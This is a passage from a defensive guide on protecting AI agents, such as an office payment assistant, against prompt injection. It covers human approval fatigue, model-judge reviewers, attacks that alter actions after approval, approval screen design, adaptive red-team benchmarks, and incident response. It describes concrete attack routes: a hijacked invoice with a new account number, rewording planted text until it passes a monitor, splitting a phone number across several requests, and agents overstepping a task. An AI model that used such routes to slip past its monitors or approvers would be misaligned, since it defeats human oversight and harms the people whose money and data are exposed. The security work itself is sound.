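A request can also fail to specify how much risk the user will accept. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a programmer asks an agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix. The report, written by a stranger, includes a command that downloads and runs a script to reproduce the bug. Running the script would help with the programmer's request, but it might also steal passwords from the computer. A judge that checks only whether the action is relevant would approve it, and human developers make the same mistake. The programmer or the employer has to decide whether to take the risk. They can decide in advance, for instance by allowing such scripts only in a sandbox with no passwords and no network access.

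Sometimes the target is unclear. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. If two of the company's suppliers have similar names, the harness should show both entries from the supplier file and let the employee choose.

Xiang and colleagues suggest asking such questions at the start of a task where possible, to avoid interruptions later. They compare the agent to a new human assistant, who asks many questions at first and fewer after learning the employer's preferences.

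### How people respond to permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests in its programming agent. That rate could be right if almost all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

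The model judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused only 6, so a second check by equally inattentive people would have caught very few of them. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the judge. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

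Other studies suggest why people stop reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. It counts 80 cases in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A harness should therefore not treat ten approvals in a row as a standing permission.

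Letting users write their own rules may not help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants reviewed every action, some reviewed only those a model referred to them, and some first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

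| Method | Requests per person | Share of overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They were then more likely to approve. The study doesn't establish why, and some may have approved because they wanted the lounge pass. The last row also covers only actions that participants had to decide on because of their own rules. For the office assistant, the company should set the important rules instead of leaving them to each employee.

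### What the laboratories use instead

Anthropic's model judge became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August 2026. If the judge blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. The judge is supposed to refuse some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even when the user requests them. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

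OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, so the user had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes only who reviews the requests, not the sandbox or its limits.

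On made-up test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of actions in which the agent overstepped and 99.3 percent of those caused by three kinds of prompt injection. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees. Both companies built these judges for programming, where most actions are harmless and many are reversible. An assistant that pays invoices can use rules about accounts and amounts to reduce requests similarly, without accepting a model's error rate on payments.

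The few requests that remain should be the most important ones. UT Austin's slides advise deciding in advance which requests must never become routine. For the office assistant, these might involve changed bank accounts, large refunds or mail to new recipients.

### When the approved action is not the one that runs

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong action if the agent is the one describing it. In Choi and colleagues' attack on programming agents, the agents described an attacker's command as a maintainer's fix. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied this problem more broadly in an experiment with 303 people, and reports that they were widely susceptible to deception through a compromised agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make the facts easy to verify.

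The details can also change after approval. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) tested this with mock payments in Agno AgentOS, a system for running agents. An administrator approved a transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user who had requested it then continued the same task with a transfer of 2,000 units to a different account. The system carried it out because it checked that no approval was outstanding but didn't compare the new transfer with the approved one. The attack worked on seven releases of AgentOS, and on LangGraph Agent Server when the access settings let the requester edit the pending action. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected the changed action. In OpenClaw, the full command was there from the start, but the approval request showed only a fragment of it. The next release fixed this.

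Kumar recommends showing the complete action and comparing it with the approved one immediately before execution. Grants tied to exact parameters serve the same purpose. But an unchanged command can still do more than the reviewer expects. In a test with no attacker, Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, allowed Claude Code to run one exact command that saves changes to a project. Wang had planted a script in the project that automatically added every modified file to the save, so in 9 of 20 runs the command also saved an edit that the user hadn't meant to include.

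A payment can go wrong in the same way if the employee approves only a supplier's name and the payment software looks up the account at the end of the day. Someone could edit the supplier file in between. The approval should therefore include the account number, and the software should stop the payment if the number on file no longer matches.

### Two screens for one payment

Suppose the email from the printing firm's hijacked mailbox has fooled the assistant. A poor approval screen shows the assistant's own account of the payment:

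```
I'm ready to pay the printing firm's invoice. The firm has
confirmed its new bank details, so this is a routine payment.

[Approve]   [Deny]   [Always allow for this supplier]
```

The word "confirmed" comes from the thief's email, and the screen leaves out both the amount and the account number. The last button would turn one mistake into a standing permission. A better screen for the same payment looks like this:

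```
PAYMENT ON HOLD: this account is not on file

Your request   "Pay the invoice the printing firm sent this morning"
Amount         £1,840.00   from the email; matches order 2217
Account        60437731    from the email; unverified
On file        51824402    23 payments since 2023
Effect         £1,840.00 would go to an account that the
               company has never paid and may be impossible
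               to recover
Unknown        whether the printing firm owns 60437731

[Call the firm first]   [Pay the account on file]   [Cancel]
```

The harness builds this screen from the employee's request, the proposed tool call, the recorded origins and the company's files. Only two numbers come from the email, so the sender can't add reassuring words. The screen has no button to pay the new account, because that first requires a phone call to the firm and an entry in the supplier file.

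This screen follows the four principles that Hossain and colleagues propose: repeat the user's request, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and let the reviewer check each claim. They tested the approach on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions using one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
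| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around the effect is uncertain, because after adjustment the data fit anything from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens. A single sentence about the effect may be too short for such cases, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the steps that led to it.

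Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. An employee who sees one false invoice a year will probably be less alert. The best screen also took about twice as long to read as the short description. The extra time matters little at three requests a day, but reading the screen for 720 requests would take more than six and a half hours.

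## Test the design against attackers who know it

The assistant now has narrower tools, fixed programs, checks on origins, limits on totals and a person who decides the hard cases. Each of these defenses lets some attacks through, and testing them one at a time doesn't show whether an attacker can get past them all. The company has to test the finished system, with its own tools, settings and policy.

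### Decide what counts as harm

The test starts with a list of outcomes that must never happen, which the company writes before anyone designs an attack. For the office assistant, the list might be:

- money goes to an account that isn't in the supplier file
- one customer's data reaches anyone except that customer and staff
- refunds exceed the monthly limits
- a supplier's account number changes without an employee's login
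- a record or an email disappears for good

Ordinary software can check each of these after a run by looking at the test bank account, the outgoing mail and the files. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the planted text affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. Where a goal has a concrete effect, the paper checks for it directly, for example in sent emails, wallet transactions or changed security settings.

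Many tests instead have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the attack worked. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human annotators. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the annotators found that the agent had complied with an injection. A majority vote of three judges from different developers agreed with the annotators much more closely.

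Simple software checks make mistakes too. The judge and the software disagreed on 10.8 percent of 41,824 attack runs. In about three quarters of these disagreements, only the judge flagged a compromise, typically because the agent had started on the attacker's goal without completing it. In the rest, only the software did, often because the agent's normal work happened to match the pattern for an attack. A tester can avoid such coincidences by planting a value that appears nowhere else, such as an invented customer's phone number.

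Narisetty and colleagues propose reporting the attack success rate together with the number of approval requests, the extra computing the defence needs, and the share of tasks completed compared with an undefended agent.

### Give the tester the policy

In their protocol, the attacker knows the policy. A company can't count on keeping its rules secret, because an outsider can learn a lot from published documentation or by trying things and seeing what happens. The tester should therefore get the design, the rules, the list of trusted sources and copies of the approval screens. Narisetty and colleagues list four things to try:

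- rewording the planted text until it gets past the monitor
- forging the origin of a piece of data
- persuading the person who approves actions
- working out secrets from what the monitor blocks

It helps to test the policy without the model first. A script proposes the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model were completely fooled, and any forbidden outcome then reveals a hole in the policy. The second round uses the real model and planted text. If $q$ is the share of attempts that fool the model, and $r$ is the share of those that go on to cause harm, then

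$$P(\text{harm})=q\,r.$$

If 2 percent of attempts fool the model and the other controls let through 10 percent of those, the attacker succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. But both figures must come from the same attacks. The wording that best fools the model may not be the best at getting past the controls, so multiplying rates from separate tests can give a result that is too high or too low.

### What fixed attacks miss

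*AutoDojo* automates a fairly ordinary attacker. Ma and colleagues have one model write injections for another model's agent, knowing only how often each attempt succeeded. Like the automated attacks of Nasr and colleagues, it learns from its earlier attempts, but it gets only six rounds and doesn't know which defence it faces. On three AgentDojo environments with a GPT-4o-mini agent, this was enough to change the results considerably:

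| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (a model that deletes injections) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (plan with a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent did better, at 7.7 percent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

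One of the successful attacks closely resembles the printing firm's email. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack put a conspicuous block of instructions in the bill, and PIGuard removed the block. AutoDojo's search began with injected instructions but arrived at false data, in an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard found nothing to remove, and the agent paid.

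More information didn't always make the attack stronger. When the attacking model also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. The model focused on evading the detector and wrote injections that were less persuasive to the agent. A company should therefore have some testers work with full knowledge and others with very little, and count every attack that succeeds.

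The test also needs an undefended agent for comparison. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a useless defence would have scored well.

### What simple tasks miss

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require replanning, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. The new tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent 33 tools instead of 20. Each also includes at least one outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. AgentDojo has few such instructions, so a defence can do well there by discarding anything that looks like an instruction.

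This strategy fails badly on AgentDyn. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7 percent of the tasks without a defence, 25.0 percent with PIGuard and 1.7 percent with ProtectAI. Progent reduced the agent's usefulness by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo but removed most of it on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

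AgentDyn's attacks are fixed, so it improves on AgentDojo mainly as a test of usefulness. Neither benchmark contains this company's work, so the company can take a few hundred past requests, replace the customer data with invented data, and run them with and without the defence.

### A small replication of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues followed their own protocol on a small scale, using Progent and Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model. They took the first eight user tasks from three AgentDojo environments, combined them with all the attacker goals in those environments, and ran each combination three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes Progent's rules. It tried to get that model to add a permission for the attacker's action by presenting the action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

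| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The researchers suspect that its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, the same conflict that weakened AutoDojo's better-informed attacks. The low success rate may therefore be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence.

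The averages include an environment where no attack worked even without Progent. Results varied little between the three runs, but all three used the same tasks, so they don't show how results would differ on other tasks. Slack had only 40 cases per run, so the drop from 10.8 to 4.2 percent is a difference of two or three cases per run. Four successful attacks in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 23 percent, and two in 40 with about 1 to 17 percent.

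Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer tasks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle, and nobody has peer-reviewed the study. They acknowledge its limits, most importantly that they did not test an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take.

### When adapted defences made no clear difference

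INFUSE gives a less favourable picture. Its agents work on 40 programming and system administration tasks, and their only tool runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on the test machine. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two defences to this setting. Their version of Progent breaks each command into basic operations and checks them against a list derived from the task. Their version of CaMeL also fixes its policy from the user's request and checks where commands send data, but it has no interpreter and no quarantined model. The table shows the attack success rate on about 200 cases per model and defence:

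| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence reduced attack success by an amount the researchers could distinguish from chance. The only clear change was the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also sharply reduced the share of tasks completed, for example from 54.0 to 17.0 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did much better. Attack success was 11.5 percent for its smaller version and 7.8 percent for its larger one, compared with 25.8 and 29.6 percent for the models they were built from.

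Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to these shell-level adaptations and say that it does not extend to every version of CaMeL or Progent. This limit matters because their CaMeL-style agent read raw outside text and chose every command after reading it, which the original CaMeL design is meant to prevent.

The attacks also suited the setting. One was an instruction to lower a version number in a project file, and another was to add an entry to a list of ignored files. If the task requires editing files, a rule that permits commands by type will probably permit these edits too.

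The scoring method may explain part of the result. The figures in the table come from the model judge, which is instructed to count an agent as compromised if it adopts the attacker's goal. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the monitor blocked the harmful command the agent attempted. This measure captures the full effect of training, which changes what the model attempts, but may leave out the harm a monitor prevents.

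Finally, these attacks did not adapt to the defences, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96 percent of cases. INFUSE is therefore decent evidence that training helps against attacks not tailored to it, and that a monitor achieves little if it guards a single tool that can do anything. It doesn't show that training is better than restricting an agent's actions. For the office assistant, it supports removing the tool that runs code.

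The harness also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple harness and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code or Codex. Only 102 worked again. Some of that drop would probably occur on any repeat, since they had picked attacks that worked the first time, but a company can't assume that a published success rate applies to its own harness.

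### Testing with real accounts

LivePI uses a real virtual machine running OpenClaw, with test accounts for email and three chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet containing a small balance. The goals of the 169 attacks include stealing wallet information, switching off the firewall and transferring money. Their success rate ranged from 10.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

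Attacks through group chats succeeded in all 15 cases with each of the five models. OpenClaw labelled every group message as coming from the user, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent directly. A simulated chat tool that labelled these messages correctly would have hidden the flaw. The company should therefore run at least some tests on a copy of the real installation, using test accounts.

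Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a set of rules for tool calls, including seven they wrote for this environment. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 27.2 percent to zero. On ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls, sending 8 to a person and blocking 1. But the researchers designed the rules for the attacks in the benchmark, and many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside the custom rules. They also counted attacks sent to a person for review as failed, which assumes the reviewer would have rejected them.

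### How much a zero proves

The limit of 2.3 percent for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios comes from a general formula. If $n$ attacks each have the same independent chance $p$ of success, the highest rate that would still produce no successes at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect score on the 629 cases in the original AgentDojo is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an attack success rate of up to 0.48 percent, or about one success in every 210 attacks. For LivePI's 169 cases, the limit is 1.8 percent. A tester would need about 3,000 attacks without a success to get the limit below 0.1 percent.

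Even these limits are optimistic, because the cases are not independent. AgentDojo's 629 cases share only 27 attacker goals. If all attacks with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 27 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 10.5 percent. The true limit is probably somewhere between that and the limit for 629 independent trials. Adding new kinds of attack therefore improves a test more than adding new wordings of old ones.

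The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the policy permits a harmful sequence of actions that nobody tested, an attacker who finds it may succeed every time, however many attempts at other sequences failed.

### Split one forbidden effect in several ways

The company can look for such sequences by choosing one forbidden effect and trying to produce it by many routes. In this example, the forbidden effect is a marked customer's phone number reaching a mailbox or server the tester controls.

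| How the number leaves | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| The assistant emails it to the tester | The rule on recipients |
| The assistant copies it into a file with a harmless name and sends the file later | The record of what went into the file |
| The assistant writes the digits as words before sending them | A rule that covers all outside mail once the assistant has read the record |
| Ten web requests carry one digit each, to different addresses | The list of permitted sites |
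| The assistant saves it in a note and sends it the next day | The note's origin label |
| The mail agent passes it to the payment agent, which puts it in a payment reference | Labels that travel with messages between agents |
| The answer on the screen includes a link that contains it | Plain-text display |

The tester first runs each route with scripted tool calls, then plants text to try to make the real model follow the same route. The final check has to detect the number in every form, including digits spelled out as words or spread over several requests.

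Each route also needs a harmless counterpart that uses similar steps for a permitted purpose, such as sending the customer her own phone number. If a monitor blocks both versions, the test provides no evidence that it can distinguish attacks from permitted actions.

The report should give the result for each route, not just the average. If the monitor blocks six of the seven routes, the average attack success rate is 14 percent, but an attacker who knows the design will use the seventh and succeed every time. A good monitor reaches the same decision however the attacker divides the task. Zhang and colleagues have not yet shown that AGATE does this.

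The company should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, a tool, the harness or the policy. The scripted part is practical to run on every change because it needs no model calls for the agent itself.

### What to log

After an attack, the company has to work out what the assistant read, what it did and why the controls allowed it. INFUSE records every action and labels each piece of text with the channel through which it arrived. LivePI records proposed tool calls separately from those that ran. The office assistant's log should do both, and for each task it should include:

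- the request, and which person or program started the task
- each piece of text that entered the context, with its origin
- each tool call the model proposed, and the exact call that ran
- the policy's version, its decision and the rule responsible
- any grant or approval, with a copy of the screen the person saw
- the effect, such as a payment number or the identifier of a sent email
- the versions of the model, harness and tools

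The harness should write this log where the assistant can't change or delete it. Blocked calls should trigger an alert, because a proposed payment to an unknown account may be the first sign of an attack that is also reaching other employees.

A complete log contains customer data and the attacker's text, so the company should restrict who can read it and delete old entries on a schedule. It should also treat the log as untrusted content. If staff ask an agent to investigate an incident, the agent will read the planted text again, so it should have no tools that can change anything or send data out.

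### Contain and undo a compromise

Suppose an employee finds that the assistant has sent a customer's record to a stranger. The company could respond in this order:

1. **Stop further effects.** Staff switch off the payment, refund and mail tools in the software that runs them, and cancel payments that are still waiting. Telling the assistant to stop is not enough, because the planted text may still be in its context.
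2. **Revoke its credentials.** The attacker may have copies of them.
3. **Save the evidence.** This includes the log, the assistant's memory and the contexts of open sessions, which a restart could erase.
4. **Find everything the text reached.** Staff trace the planted text to its source, then follow the recorded links from there, as they would for a poisoned memory entry.
5. **Undo what they can.** They restore changed records from a backup, ask the bank to recall false payments, and tell the customers whose data got out.
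6. **Restart with less power.** The assistant gets a fresh context, a clean memory and read-only tools. It regains each of the others only after the original attack and several variations of it have failed in a test.

The company should rehearse this before a real attack. A tester can plant a harmless marked note in the assistant's memory and measure how long staff take to notice it, switch off the tools and find every copy. The longer these steps take, the more damage an attack can do. The end-of-day delay on payments, for example, helps only if staff notice an attack within a few hours. If they take three days, up to three days' payments will already have gone out.
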